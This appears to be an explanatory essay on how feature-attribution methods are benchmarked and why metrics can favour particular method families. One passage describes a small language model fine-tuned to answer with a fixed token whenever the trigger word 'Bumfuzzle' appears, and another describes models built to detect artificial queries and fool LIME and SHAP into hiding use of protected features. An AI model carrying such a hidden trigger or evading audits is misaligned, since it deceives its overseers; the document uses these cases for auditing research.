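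The choice of baseline matters just as much. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (Geada, Teofili and colleagues, 2021) computes Shapley values for the sum of four features at the input (1, 2, 3, 4). With a baseline of zero, the values are (1, 2, 3, 4). With 100 random points between 0 and 10 as the baseline, they are about (−3.85, −3.23, −2.34, −0.93), so every sign changes and the order by magnitude reverses. The cosine similarity of the two vectors is −0.68, but their Pearson correlation is 0.98, because the second is roughly the first minus a constant. The change of baseline would hardly affect XAI-Bench's measure in this example.

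A metric may favour a method that resembles it, but the scores still have to show an advantage. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the method breakDown had the worst Shapley score, −0.127, but the best score on monotonicity, which tests whether features ranked higher have larger effects as they are added one by one. Liu and colleagues explain that breakDown greedily picks the features with the largest effects, which suits this metric. The evidence for an advantage is weak, because breakDown scored 0.562 against 0.525 for random numbers, and on simulated wine data it came last with 0.493, below random.

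### Eight methods as local approximations

Perturbation metrics seem neutral because they have no reference attribution. A framework by Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, helps to show why they can favour a family of methods too. They treat an attribution as the weights of a linear model that approximates f near x. Choosing a neighbourhood and a loss, meaning a measure of how badly the linear model fits, determines the best weights:

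a* = the a that minimises E[loss(f, linear model with weights a)],

where the average runs over the altered inputs in the neighbourhood. Han and colleagues show that eight methods each solve this problem for a different combination.

| Method | Neighbourhood | What the linear model has to match |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | x plus Gaussian noise | outputs |
| SmoothGrad | x plus Gaussian noise | gradients |
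| Gradient | x plus Gaussian noise, as its width shrinks to zero | gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | x multiplied by a random number from 0 to 1 | gradients |
| Gradient × input | x multiplied by a number approaching 1 | gradients |
| LIME | x with random features set to zero, mostly close to x | outputs |
| KernelSHAP (SHAP's standard form) | x with random features set to zero, with Shapley weights | outputs |
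| Occlusion | x with one feature set to zero | drop in output |

C-LIME is a version of LIME that uses continuous noise and fits slopes, much as LIME does with OpenXAI's settings. The row labelled LIME is for the version that codes features as present or absent.

For the SmoothGrad row, the loss is the average of ‖∇f(x + h) − a‖² over the noise h. The vector with the smallest average squared distance from a set of vectors is their mean, so the minimiser a* is the average gradient, which is SmoothGrad. As the noise narrows, the points x + h approach x, and the average approaches the exact gradient at x. With enough samples, C-LIME gives the same answer as SmoothGrad for noise of the same width. Guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation don't fit the framework.

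An example with one feature shows how much the neighbourhood matters. For f(x) = x³ at x = 1, the gradient is 3. SmoothGrad with a noise width of 1 averages 3(1 + h)² over the noise h and gives 6. Occlusion and Integrated Gradients, with a baseline of 0, both give 1. The table shows the mean squared error from using each score as a slope to predict the change in output.

| Score | Noise of width 0.1 | Noise of width 1 | x set to 0 |
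|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (gradient) | 0.003 | 42 | 4 |
| 6 (SmoothGrad, width 1) | 0.091 | 33 | 25 |
| 1 (occlusion, Integrated Gradients) | 0.044 | 58 | 0 |

Each score has the lowest error in one column, so an evaluator who reports only one column decides which score looks best, perhaps without intending to.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Han and colleagues prove this as a theorem. Let D be the smallest worst-case loss over the whole input domain that any linear model (or any model in whichever simple class the evaluator allows) can achieve. If an explanation fits f closely throughout one neighbourhood, then there is another neighbourhood in which its largest loss is at least D.

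The proof uses the input where the explanation fits worst. The loss there is at least D, because no model in the class has a worst-case loss below D. The second neighbourhood is the straight line from x to that input. For example, the best line for x² between −1 and 1 is the constant ½, whose largest squared error is ¼, so D is ¼. The tangent at 0 is the constant 0, which fits very well near 0 but has a squared error of 1 at x = 1.

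The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. The second neighbourhood may include an input that no user cares about, and the theorem bounds only the largest loss, not the average. It also does not show that another explanation would do better in that neighbourhood. The x³ table makes the practical point more directly. Han and colleagues are right to conclude that it makes no sense to look for the best explanation before specifying a neighbourhood.

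If f is linear, D is zero and the theorem rules nothing out. Han and colleagues use this case for a test they call model recovery. When the model belongs to the simple class, a method should return the model itself for some setting of its noise. They trained a linear regression on life-expectancy data from the World Health Organization, with 20 features, and explained 100 test predictions. The gradient and SmoothGrad recovered the weights. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input recovered the weights multiplied by the input. Logistic regression on HELOC gave similar results.

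This test also uses the gradient as its reference, though less obviously. In the running example, (3, 2, −1) passes and (0.3, 2, −3) fails. But the second vector also reproduces the model exactly if its inputs record which features are present, since adding the entries for the present features gives the right output for all eight combinations. The second vector fails because Han and colleagues require the simple model to take the same inputs as f, which here are feature values.

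They set this requirement because switching features on and off can miss how a continuous model behaves in between. For example, sin(πx) is 0 at both x = 1 and x = 0, so occlusion, which sets x to zero, gives a score of 0 at x = 1 even though the slope there is −π. For binary data, which has no values in between, they recommend LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion. They also show that Integrated Gradients passes the test when it isn't multiplied by the input, which is how OpenXAI ran it.

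### Why a measure of fit has a winner by definition

Rawal and colleagues apply the same idea to metrics. Suppose that a metric uses the attribution to predict how the output changes when the input moves by h, and then averages the squared error over a neighbourhood:

L(a) = E[(f(x + h) − f(x) − Σ aᵢhᵢ)²].

For each input, some attribution a* minimises L. A method that returns a* for every input therefore has the lowest possible average loss. An evaluator who chooses the neighbourhood and the loss has defined this best-scoring method before running any candidates.

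For squared error, a little more algebra shows how the metric ranks all the other methods. If the noise is Gaussian, independent across features and of width s, then

L(a) = L(a*) + s²‖a − a*‖².

This follows from writing Σ aᵢhᵢ as Σ a*ᵢhᵢ + Σ (aᵢ − a*ᵢ)hᵢ and expanding the square. The cross term is zero because a* minimises L, and the last term is the variance of Σ (aᵢ − a*ᵢ)hᵢ. In the x³ example with noise of width 1, a* is 6 and L(a*) is 33. The formula gives 33 + 3² = 42 for the gradient and 33 + 5² = 58 for occlusion, as in the table.

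So at each input this metric ranks methods by their Euclidean distance from a*, which gives the same ranking as explicitly using a* as the reference attribution. Here a* is the average gradient over the noise, and it approaches the exact gradient as the noise narrows. When Rawal and colleagues instead use a neighbourhood of copies of the input in which some features take their average values, SHAP scores best.

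The argument applies to Rawal and colleagues' own alternative as well as to the metrics they dislike, because one could also search for the top features that score best on that alternative. Nearly every metric has some set of features that scores best, so this can't by itself be an objection to a metric.

### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, built a metric of this kind on purpose. They subtract a random perturbation I from the input and define the infidelity of an attribution as

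E[(Σ Iᵢaᵢ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²].

This is L(a) with h = −I, except that the evaluator can choose a perturbation of any size and form. Lower scores are better. Yeh and colleagues work out which attribution scores best for several choices of perturbation.

| Perturbation | Attribution with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| A step in one feature, shrinking to zero | the gradient |
| One feature set to zero | occlusion, after multiplying by x |
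| Random sets of features set to zero, with Shapley weights | Shapley values, after multiplying by x |
| The whole input replaced by the baseline b | any attribution that is complete after multiplying by x − b |

In the last row, the perturbation never varies, so it gives one equation for n unknowns, and many attributions tie.

The infidelity calculation depends on whether the attributions have already been multiplied by x. In the running example, setting all three features to zero gives I = (0.1, 1, 3) and changes the output from −0.7 to 0, so f(x) − f(x − I) is −0.7. The gradient predicts this exactly, since 0.1 × 3 + 1 × 2 − 3 × 1 = −0.7. Putting gradient × input into the same formula gives 0.1 × 0.3 + 1 × 2 − 3 × 3 = −6.97, because it multiplies by the feature values twice. The correct prediction for this method is the sum of its entries, which is −0.7. An evaluator who uses the gradient's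 formula for gradient × input and SHAP will give them very poor infidelity scores, even on a linear model that they describe perfectly. Yeh and colleagues recommend comparing the two kinds of attribution separately.

The experiments by Yeh and colleagues turned out as the theory predicts. On handwritten digits, with perturbations towards a noisy baseline, the attribution that minimises infidelity scored 0.51, SmoothGrad 1.84 and the plain gradient 4.12. When they removed square patches instead and compared methods in their multiplied form, the attribution that minimises infidelity for square patches scored 0.46, SHAP 1.20 and gradient × input 2.38. When they used the perturbation that defines SHAP, SHAP had the lowest infidelity. They write that the first two wins were "as expected", since the winning attributions optimise the metric directly.

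### PGI and PGU

OpenXAI's two perturbation metrics are less transparent. PGI stands for prediction gap on important feature perturbation. Let T be the k features with the largest absolute attributions, and add noise h to those features only:

PGI = E|f(x + h_T) − f(x)|.

PGU does the same to the remaining, unimportant features. A good attribution should have a high PGI and a low PGU.

PGI does not compare a predicted change with the true one, so it is not interchangeable with LIME in general. Rawal and colleagues argue that it is, except that it measures fit over a Gaussian neighbourhood with absolute instead of squared error. They also argue that it converges to the gradient as the noise narrows. But the attribution affects PGI only by selecting the features in T. Zhou and Shah call such metrics value-agnostic because every attribution that ranks the features in the same order gets the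 same score. PGI ranks them by magnitude, so the gradient with all its signs flipped, (−3, −2, 1), gets the same score as the gradient, although it would do very badly on infidelity.

The claim about narrow noise is right, but it needs a different derivation. For small h, the change in output is close to Σ gᵢhᵢ over the features in T, where g is the gradient. If every feature gets independent noise of width s, this sum is normally distributed with a standard deviation of s√(Σ gᵢ²). The average size of a normal variable centred on zero is about 0.80 standard deviations, so

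PGI ≈ 0.80 s √(Σ gᵢ²), summing over the features in T.

For every k, this is largest when T holds the k features with the steepest slopes. Ranking features by the gradient therefore gives the highest PGI and, by the same reasoning, the lowest PGU.

With wider noise, neither the gradient nor a linear fit has to win. Add a second feature with a tiny effect to the anomaly detector:

f(x) = σ(x₁²) + 0.001x₂ at x₁ = 0.

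The slope in x₁ is 0. A linear fit also gives x₁ a weight of 0 at any noise width, because the function is symmetric in x₁, so the gradient and the linear fit both rank x₂ first. But noise of width 0.1 in x₁ changes the output by about 0.0025 on average, while the same noise in x₂ changes it by only 0.00008. PGI therefore scores the opposite ranking higher, even when LIME uses the same noise.

The width of the noise matters even more when the model has a threshold. Rawal and colleagues use a model that outputs 1 if x₁ is positive and 0 otherwise, at the input (2, 2). Only x₁ affects the output, and its PGI is the probability that the noise pushes it below zero. That probability is 0.00003 for a width of 0.5, 0.02 for a width of 1 and 0.16 for a width of 2. At a width of 0.5, an evaluator who draws a few hundred samples would probably record a PGI of 0 for both features. Wide noise separates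 the features but produces inputs unlike the data.

For logistic regression, however, ranking features by gradient scores best at every noise width. Noise on the features in T shifts the log-odds by a normally distributed amount. The wider that distribution, the larger the average change in probability, and it is widest when T contains the features with the largest coefficients. This affects how to interpret OpenXAI's results on HELOC, where all the features are continuous.

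| Method | Feature agreement with the coefficients | PGI |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients without multiplication | 1.000 | 0.076 |
| LIME | 0.910 | 0.076 |
| Gradient × input | 0.205 | 0.046 |
| SHAP | 0.195 | 0.045 |
| Random | 0.149 | 0.039 |

Agarwal and colleagues present the two scores as different kinds of evidence, one based on a ground truth and the other, PGI, on the model's predictions. If PGI adds noise of the same width to every feature, both scores favour methods that rank features by the size of their coefficients. Agreement between the scores therefore adds little support for the gradient.

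A small change to the noise can make the other family score higher. The table compares two rankings of the features in the running example, by gradient (x₁, x₂, x₃) and by gradient × input (x₃, x₂, x₁). The entries for the two kinds of noise omit the factor of 0.80 and the overall noise level, which are the same for both rankings.

| Perturbation of the top features | Gradient ranking, k = 1 | Gradient × input ranking, k = 1 | Gradient ranking, k = 2 | Gradient × input ranking, k = 2 |
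|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of equal width | 3 | 1 | 3.61 | 2.24 |
| Noise in proportion to each feature's value | 0.3 | 3 | 2.02 | 3.61 |
| Features set to zero | 0.3 | 3 | 2.3 | 1 |

Making the noise proportional to the value, as Geada and colleagues do in their version of LIME, reverses the result here for both values of k.

In the last row, setting x₃ to zero raises the output by 3, and then setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 2, so the two changes partly cancel. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) states that an appropriate perturbation can make PGI emulate SHAP or LIME exactly. Setting features to zero does not achieve this. The exact Shapley values rank the features x₃, x₂, x₁, but at k = 2 the largest change, 2.7, comes from removing x₃ and x₁.

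Han and colleagues saw the same switch between families in a trained network with three hidden layers, using the life-expectancy data. They perturbed the features that each attribution ranked lowest. When they set features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input did best. When they added Gaussian noise, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. They found the same pattern for top-ranked features and for their other models and datasets.

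Evaluations of text classifiers provide a further example, because they usually delete words. Zhou and Shah scored attributions for a film-review classifier by comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. LIME scored 0.649, SHAP 0.578 and the gradient 0.218, the lowest of the five standard methods they tested. Deletion may not be the only cause of the gradient's low score, because they used the length of each word's gradient, which doesn't show whether the word supports or opposes the prediction. An attribution found by searching for the best score reached 0.720. They also measured the rank correlation between the attributions and the effects of deleting single words. Occlusion scored exactly 1.000 because its attributions are those effects, and LIME came second with 0.527.

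### When favouring a method is fair

An evaluation should favour the method that answers the user's question. The gradient should score highest if an engineer is worried about small sensor errors, and a method with a baseline should score highest if a lender is comparing an applicant with that baseline. Liu and colleagues likewise recommend correlation with exact Shapley values for comparing methods explicitly designed to approximate them.

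*Rule of Thumb* (2026), like Rawal and colleagues, objects that OpenXAI's scores for logistic regression reward methods that give the same feature importances for every input. This is a serious fault if the benchmark is meant to address the lender's question, but not if it is meant to address the engineer's. The scores can't show which question it should address.

Yeh and colleagues ran an experiment in which the favoured method was also the useful one. They made pictures with a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, and trained one network that relied on the picture and another that relied on the caption. Sixteen people looked at attributions and guessed which half each network was using. Yeh and colleagues defined infidelity by removing one half at a time, and one of the attributions they tested was the one that minimises it. This attribution was certain to score best on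 infidelity, whether or not it helped people. People guessed correctly 88% of the time with it, and 47% to 53% of the time, close to chance, with the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. Each figure rests on only 32 guesses, but the gap is large. The perturbation worked well because it matched the question people were asked, and the researchers could choose it because they knew where the captions were.

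Choosing the question last lets an evaluator pick one that favours a particular method. In the running example, making the noise proportional to the feature values is enough for gradient × input to win, and the resulting table would look like an ordinary benchmark. The win would be reference bias, since the method describes the model no better than before. An evaluator can guard against this by writing down the question, the neighbourhood and the size of the changes before computing any scores, and justifying each without referring to the methods.

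It also helps to work out in advance which attribution would score best on a metric and ask whether users would want it. For example, Yeh and colleagues also define a sensitivity metric, which measures how much an attribution changes when the input changes slightly. An attribution that is the same for every input and model gets a perfect score, but users would not want it. Low sensitivity may still be desirable, but only among attributions that have already passed some test of faithfulness.

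If users would want the method that scores best, the evaluator has to explain why anyone should use another one. When the exact gradient is the reference, the evaluator can reasonably answer that users may only be able to query the model, or that the gradient may be too noisy to read. The comparison then shows how closely the alternatives approximate the gradient.

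## Checking and reporting a ranking with evidence that does not use gradients

Comparing a method with exact gradients shows only how closely it approximates the gradient. To learn more, an evaluator needs tests whose results don't depend on choosing the gradient as the reference. The easiest way to start is with a model whose workings the evaluator knows completely, since there is little reason to trust a method on a trained network if it fails there. The evaluator can then intervene on the trained model, and finally run a test that uses only real data.

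### Networks with hand-set weights

Designing the data does not guarantee a known answer. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on two images, each with one object in the middle and another near the edge. Either object was enough to tell the images apart. The trained network classified both images correctly from the edge objects alone, but did no better than guessing from the central objects alone.

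Zhang and colleagues therefore set a network's weights by hand. The network takes images with four patches of different colours on a dark grey background, counts the pixels of each patch colour and picks the most common colour. The correct attribution is +1 for a pixel of the winning colour, −1 for a pixel of any other patch colour and 0 for the background. They score methods by precision (the share of the attribution that falls on relevant pixels) and recall (how close the relevant pixels come to their full value of 1). A method fails if its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is below 0.5.

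Integrated Gradients failed with a black baseline (0, 0, 0), the usual default, and passed when the baseline was the true background colour (20, 20, 20). On a scale that goes up to 255, a person would barely see the difference between these colours. Occlusion showed the same pattern. LIME's result depended on the software that divided the image into regions. It failed with one program, passed with a second, and passed even a stricter threshold of 0.6 with a third. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign.

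The ranking tables leave out the plain gradient, and this network would not have been a fair test of it. The network recognises a colour value N with a tent-shaped function, built from ReLUs, that equals 1 at N and falls to 0 at N − 1 and N + 1. Every coloured pixel therefore sits at the tip of a tent, where the slope jumps from 1 to −1 and no derivative exists. The slope that software returns there depends on how it defines the derivative of ReLU at zero, and is 1 if that derivative is set to 0 and −1 if it is set to 1.

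The correct values also favour methods that measure what happens when a pixel changes to the background colour, as occlusion and Integrated Gradients do with the right baseline, because the values record that same effect. Even then, they are only approximate. If the explained output is the winning colour's probability, removing a pixel of colour k changes it roughly in proportion to the probability of colour k. With 12 pixels of the winning colour, 11 of a second and 5 of a third, removing a pixel of the second colour changes the output about 400 times as much as removing one of the third, but both pixels have a correct value of −1.

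The scoring also favors methods that spread attribution evenly across the relevant pixels, because Zhang and colleagues divide the attributions by the largest one of the same sign before computing recall. Suppose a method puts all its attribution on the 100 relevant pixels, giving one a value of 1 and the rest 0.2. Its precision is 1, but its recall is 0.21 and its F1 score 0.34, so it fails. Evaluators who use this benchmark should report precision separately.

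### Tests of one behaviour at a time

A failure on the colour-counting network does not show which part of the network caused it. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small networks that each do one thing, such as cancelling one feature with another, much as programmers write a separate test for each function. They worked out the correct attributions by setting features to zero, except for AND and OR, where they shared the credit among the features that would have to flip. The table gives the mean squared error of four methods, where 0 is perfect. Shapley sampling estimates Shapley values from random orders of the features.

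| Behaviour of the network | Gradient × input | Integrated Gradients | Shapley sampling | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| One feature cancels another | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.055 | 0.179 |
| One feature sets another's weight | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.099 |
| A value of zero matters | 11.899 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| AND | 0.094 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.064 |
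| OR | 3.287 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.064 |

Lee and colleagues did not test the plain gradient, which would fail even the first row. The correct answer for a weighted sum is each weight times its feature's value. In the running example, f(x) = 3x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃ at (0.1, 1, 3), the correct answer is (0.3, 2, −3). The gradient is (3, 2, −1), which has a mean squared error of 3.76.

The answers for cancelling and weight-setting features also depend on the order in which features are set to zero. Suppose that feature x has a weight of 2 when a yes-or-no feature c is 0 and a weight of 5 when c is 1, and that both features equal 1. The output is 5. Lee and colleagues set x to zero first, which removes the whole output, so x gets 5 and c gets 0. Setting c to zero first would give 3 to c and 2 to x. Shapley values average the two orders, giving 3.5 to x and 1.5 to c, which counts as an error against Lee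 and colleagues' answer even if the computation is exact. In the cancellation test, Lee and colleagues remove the yes-or-no feature first.

The test in the fourth row is meant to catch methods that overlook an important zero, such as a heart rate of 0. Gradient × input always gives such a feature an attribution of 0, and Lee and colleagues argue that a good method should not. But their formula measures how much the output changes when the feature is set to zero, so the correct answer for a feature that is already zero is also 0. The error of 11.899 must come from inputs where the feature equals 1 and the slope does not match the change in output between 0 and 1. Testing the case they describe would require a baseline of 1.

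Gradient × input's large error on OR is specific to the hand-built network. On networks that learned OR from data, its error was 0.066, about the same as the 0.068 for LIME with a penalty. The inputs are always 1 or −1, so the slopes depend on how each network behaves between those two values. A method's failure on a hand-built network therefore shows that it can fail, but is weak evidence of how often it will fail on trained networks.

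These tests are perhaps most useful for finding faulty software. In one network, some features add the same amount to every logit and so cannot affect the probabilities. DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline back through the network, should give those features zero attribution. The version in Captum, a widely used library, gave them an average squared attribution of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this error to a normalisation step that Captum applied to probabilities, although the method's inventors had recommended it for logits. Applying the step to logits reduced the error to 0.

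### Altered datasets

Trained networks need a different approach. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, make sure that a network uses a particular part of the image by making everything else useless:

1. Take photographs of two bird species and assign each photograph a new label by coin flip, so that the bird no longer predicts the label.
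2. Alter the photographs with one of the labels, for example by adding a watermark or blurring a region.
3. Train a network, and keep it only if its accuracy on new photographs is above 95%.
4. Measure what share of the attribution, ignoring signs, falls on the region that the alteration can affect.

A network that did not use the alteration would perform at chance, and its probability of reaching 95% accuracy on 200 test photographs would be less than one in 10⁴⁰. Of the 100 networks that Zhou and colleagues trained, 70 reached 95%, and a correct attribution for these networks should lie almost entirely within the region.

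None of the five methods tested (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) did this consistently. SHAP did best, with 69% of its attribution on regions that covered 40% of the image. A random map would put 40% there, so SHAP got about halfway from chance to a perfect score. The methods often detected a watermark better than the absence of one. The network can base its prediction on either, so the region has to be the same for both labels. Otherwise, an evaluator would penalise a method for correctly attributing a prediction to the empty corner of an unmarked photograph.

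In a variation, Zhou and colleagues kept each original label with probability r, which made the birds informative again. They used Shapley values to divide the network's accuracy above chance between the altered region and the rest of the image. For a perfect classifier, the region's share is at least 1.5 − r, or 80% when r is 0.7. With watermarks, SHAP's attribution to the region fell as r rose, as it should. The gradient also followed the predicted range, but only on images that had the watermark. Neither method showed this pattern for the other alterations.

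The answer in the main experiment is less biased than the earlier ones because it specifies only where the attribution should be, not its size. If a network completely ignores a pixel, the gradient, occlusion and SHAP should all give that pixel 0. But 95% accuracy does not prove that the network ignores every pixel outside the region. Suppose an image has 10 pixels in the region, each with a slope of 1, and 90 outside it, each with a slope of 0.1. The region receives only 53% of the total, although every slope is correct and the outside pixels may never change a prediction. The measure therefore favours methods that produce concentrated maps.

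Results also depend on the type of network. Lee and colleagues placed shapes on textured backgrounds that carried no information about the label. Gradient × input put 96% of its attribution on the shape in a convolutional network, but 71% in a vision transformer, which can combine any parts of an image from its first layers. Zhou and colleagues recommend that before explaining a real model, developers do a "dry run" in which they train a similar model that is certain to use known features and check that their chosen method finds them.

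### Removing features from the trained model

The dry run still uses a substitute for the model that people want to understand. An evaluator can remove features from that model's inputs and watch its output, but the results may reflect the model's reaction to strange inputs. Zhang and colleagues could measure this effect because they knew the right answer. They built two versions of the colour-counting network, one that ignores unfamiliar colours and one that responds to them unpredictably. They then ranked eight attribution methods by three removal tests and compared each ranking with the one based on the known answer.

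| Test | What the evaluator does | Rank correlation, unfamiliar colours ignored | Rank correlation, unpredictable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | restores pixels, highest attribution first | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | removes pixels, highest attribution first | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | removes random sets and compares the change with their total attribution | 0.81 | 0.65 |

All three tests did worse on the network that reacted unpredictably, and insertion's ranking no longer correlated with the known one. With only eight methods, though, the correlation between two unrelated rankings typically varies by about 0.38 either side of zero, so a single drop of 0.40 could be chance. Some of the disagreement would remain even without strange inputs, because insertion and deletion use only the order of the pixels, while the F1 score also depends on the sizes of the attributions.

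Removal tests also have trouble with backup features. Zhou and colleagues point out that in an "or" pair, these tests score whichever feature is removed first as useless. Retraining the model after each removal avoids strange inputs but does not solve this problem. If a model relies on x₁, and a retrained model does equally well with x₂, the unchanged accuracy would suggest that the original model did not rely on x₁.

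In text, an evaluator can delete whole words. An experiment by Lee and colleagues shows how badly gradients can perform compared with this approach. They fine-tuned a small language model to reply with one fixed token whenever a prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". The score is roughly the trigger word's share of the positive attribution, and the number after the ± sign is the standard deviation.

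| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Occlusion, one token at a time | 1.000 ± 0.000 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.669 ± 0.066 |
| LIME | 0.367 ± 0.113 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.135 ± 0.168 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.040 ± 0.239 |

Occlusion's perfect score is expected because training made the reply depend on whether the word was there. The low score for Integrated Gradients is more informative. Lee and colleagues suggest the method scored low because its straight path from an empty token to a real one passes through points that don't correspond to any token. In a version of the model that kept more of its general ability, no method scored above 0.08, so the difference between the methods may be smaller in ordinary models.

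### Patching a language model's activations

To find out which internal components of a language model produced an answer, researchers change the activations, the numbers that components pass to one another. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts, such as one asking for the capital of France and one asking for the capital of Italy, and save the activations from the second run. They then repeat the first run with one component's activation replaced by its saved value. The change in output, for example in the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", is the exact effect of that swap.

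Here the gradient stops being the reference and becomes one of the candidates. A model with 10,000 components needs 10,000 patched runs for each pair of prompts. A cheaper estimate of a component's effect is

Σ (a′ᵢ − aᵢ) · ∂f/∂aᵢ,

where aᵢ and a′ᵢ are the numbers in its activation on the first and second prompts. Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every component at once. Apart from its sign, it is gradient × input with the second prompt as the baseline.

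The estimate fails when the output flattens, as the gradient does for inputs. Suppose the output is 10σ(a), where σ is the logistic function, and the swap moves a from 5 to −5. The exact effect is −9.87. The slope at a = 5 is only 0.066, so the estimate is −0.66 and misses 93% of the effect. Averaging the slope at five evenly spaced points between the two activations, as Integrated Gradients does, gives −9.91, an error of 0.4%. Attention layers, which set how much each word draws on the others, contain softmax functions that flatten similarly.

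An evaluator can check the gradient estimate against exact patches on a random sample of components. Checking only the components that the gradient ranks highest would miss those with large effects but small gradients. Exact patching measures the effect of swapping in activations from one particular second prompt, so a different second prompt can give a different result. A component may also appear to do nothing if another can take over its role. Patching two components together can reveal such backups, but the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of components.

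### Predicting from real data

All these interventions can put a model in a state that it would never reach in use. Rawal and colleagues avoid this in AXE, the alternative that they propose to reference attributions and perturbation metrics. An attribution scores well if its top features are enough to guess the model's prediction from real examples. For each explained input, AXE does the following:

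1. Find the n features with the largest absolute attributions, and ignore all the others.
2. Find the k inputs in the dataset that are closest on those n features.
3. Use the model's predictions for these neighbours to guess its prediction for the explained input.

The final score is the share of inputs for which the guess is right. The printed steps leave the explained input in the dataset, where it would be its own nearest neighbour, so an implementation needs to exclude it.

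Rawal and colleagues illustrate the method with one patient for whom a neural network predicts diabetes. With n = 4 and k = 5, the gradient gets a score of 0.4, LIME 0.6, Integrated Gradients 0.8 and SHAP 1.0. For a single input, each score is the share of neighbours with the same prediction, so a difference of 0.2 is one neighbour. The gradient and SHAP therefore differ by three neighbours of one patient, which is too little evidence to rank explainers.

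Rawal and colleagues' stronger evidence comes from models built to deceive LIME and SHAP. The models follow an earlier attack, which works because both methods query a model on artificial inputs. The attacker's model uses only a protected feature, such as race or sex, for real people, but switches to a harmless feature when an input looks artificial. LIME or SHAP then reports the harmless feature as the important one. Rawal and colleagues recreated ten such models with data on credit, reoffending and crime rates. They wrote the attributions by hand, with a single important feature in each, and checked whether three metrics scored the attribution to the protected feature above those to the decoys.

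| Metric | Failures in ten models |
|---|---|
| PGU (noise on the unimportant features) | 7 |
| PGI (noise on the important features) | 3 |
| AXE | 0 |

In the credit model built to fool LIME, PGI was 0.148 for the decoy and 0.032 for the protected feature, while AXE was 0.68 and 1.00. PGI correctly reflects the decoy's effect on the model's output for artificial inputs, but an auditor wants to know how the model treats real applicants.

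The test was easy for AXE in one respect, because the protected feature alone determines the prediction for real people, and neighbours who share it therefore almost always have the same prediction. The decoys never scored above 0.77, which suggests none of them was a close stand-in for the protected feature. The experiment also provides no evidence about gradients, because these models output only 0 or 1 and their gradients are zero almost everywhere. In January 2026, Rawal and colleagues published a shorter follow-up on how explanations can distinguish models that make nearly the same predictions. It reuses the results of this experiment, so it is not a replication.

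The main objection to AXE follows from its second step. The neighbours show which features are associated with a prediction, but a feature can be associated with a prediction without the model using it. Suppose a model approves applicants whose salary plus bonus exceeds a threshold and ignores a third column, total pay. With n = 1, an attribution that names total pay gets a nearly perfect score and one that names salary gets a lower score, although only salary of the two affects the model. Similarly, in the credit audit from the start, if income is a good stand-in for ethnicity, AXE will give a high score to an attribution that hides the discrimination. Changing total pay or income while holding the other features fixed would expose the error, so it is useful to combine AXE with direct interventions.

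AXE also favours one family of attribution methods. In the running example, the features are independent and normally distributed, with means (0, 1, 1) and standard deviations 0.1, 1 and 5. Suppose the model predicts "yes" when f(x) is positive and "no" otherwise. At (0.1, 1, 3) the output is −0.7, so the prediction is "no". Among inputs with the same x₃, 69% also get a "no", compared with 42% for the same x₂ and 40% for the same x₁. Guessing the majority prediction among these inputs is therefore right only for x₃. As a result, AXE favours SHAP with the average input as its baseline, which ranks x₃ first, over the gradient, which ranks x₁ first.

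In a linear model with independent features, learning the value of feature i shifts the expected output by its SHAP value, wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ). When SHAP beats the gradient on AXE, part of the reason may therefore be that AXE tests for the same quantity that SHAP computes. Standardising the features first would remove the gradient's disadvantage in this example, because its largest entry would then also be the one for x₃.

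### When the checks disagree

An evaluator who runs several of these checks will probably get different rankings. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that more careful measurement cannot always reconcile them. They prove that infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can each reverse another's ranking of two explanations of the same prediction.

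A small model shows how. Its four features are all 1, and removing one sets it to 0:

f = 0.5(x₁ or x₂) + 0.5(x₃ and x₄).

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree even when both are measured exactly. Suppose that one explanation selects x₁ and another selects x₃. Keeping only x₁ preserves half of the output, while keeping only x₃ preserves none of it, so x₁ scores better on sufficiency. Removing x₁ changes nothing, because x₂ replaces it, while removing x₃ halves the output, so x₃ scores better on comprehensiveness.

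Shanklin and colleagues describe each criterion by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the responses into one score. They rewrite eight criteria in this form and sort them into three groups.

| What the explanation has to get right | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Its numbers predict or track changes in output | infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
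| Disturbing the named features changes the output | comprehensiveness, area over the perturbation curve, PGI |
| The named features support the output, or disturbing the others leaves it unchanged | sufficiency, insertion, PGU |

On their view, an explanation is "faithful" if its claim about the model is accurate, but a list of features doesn't specify a claim. It could mean that the prediction depends on these features or that they are enough to produce it, so the claim has to come from how people use the explanation. The framework covers only tests that compare a fixed model's outputs on different inputs, so it excludes retraining and activation patching.

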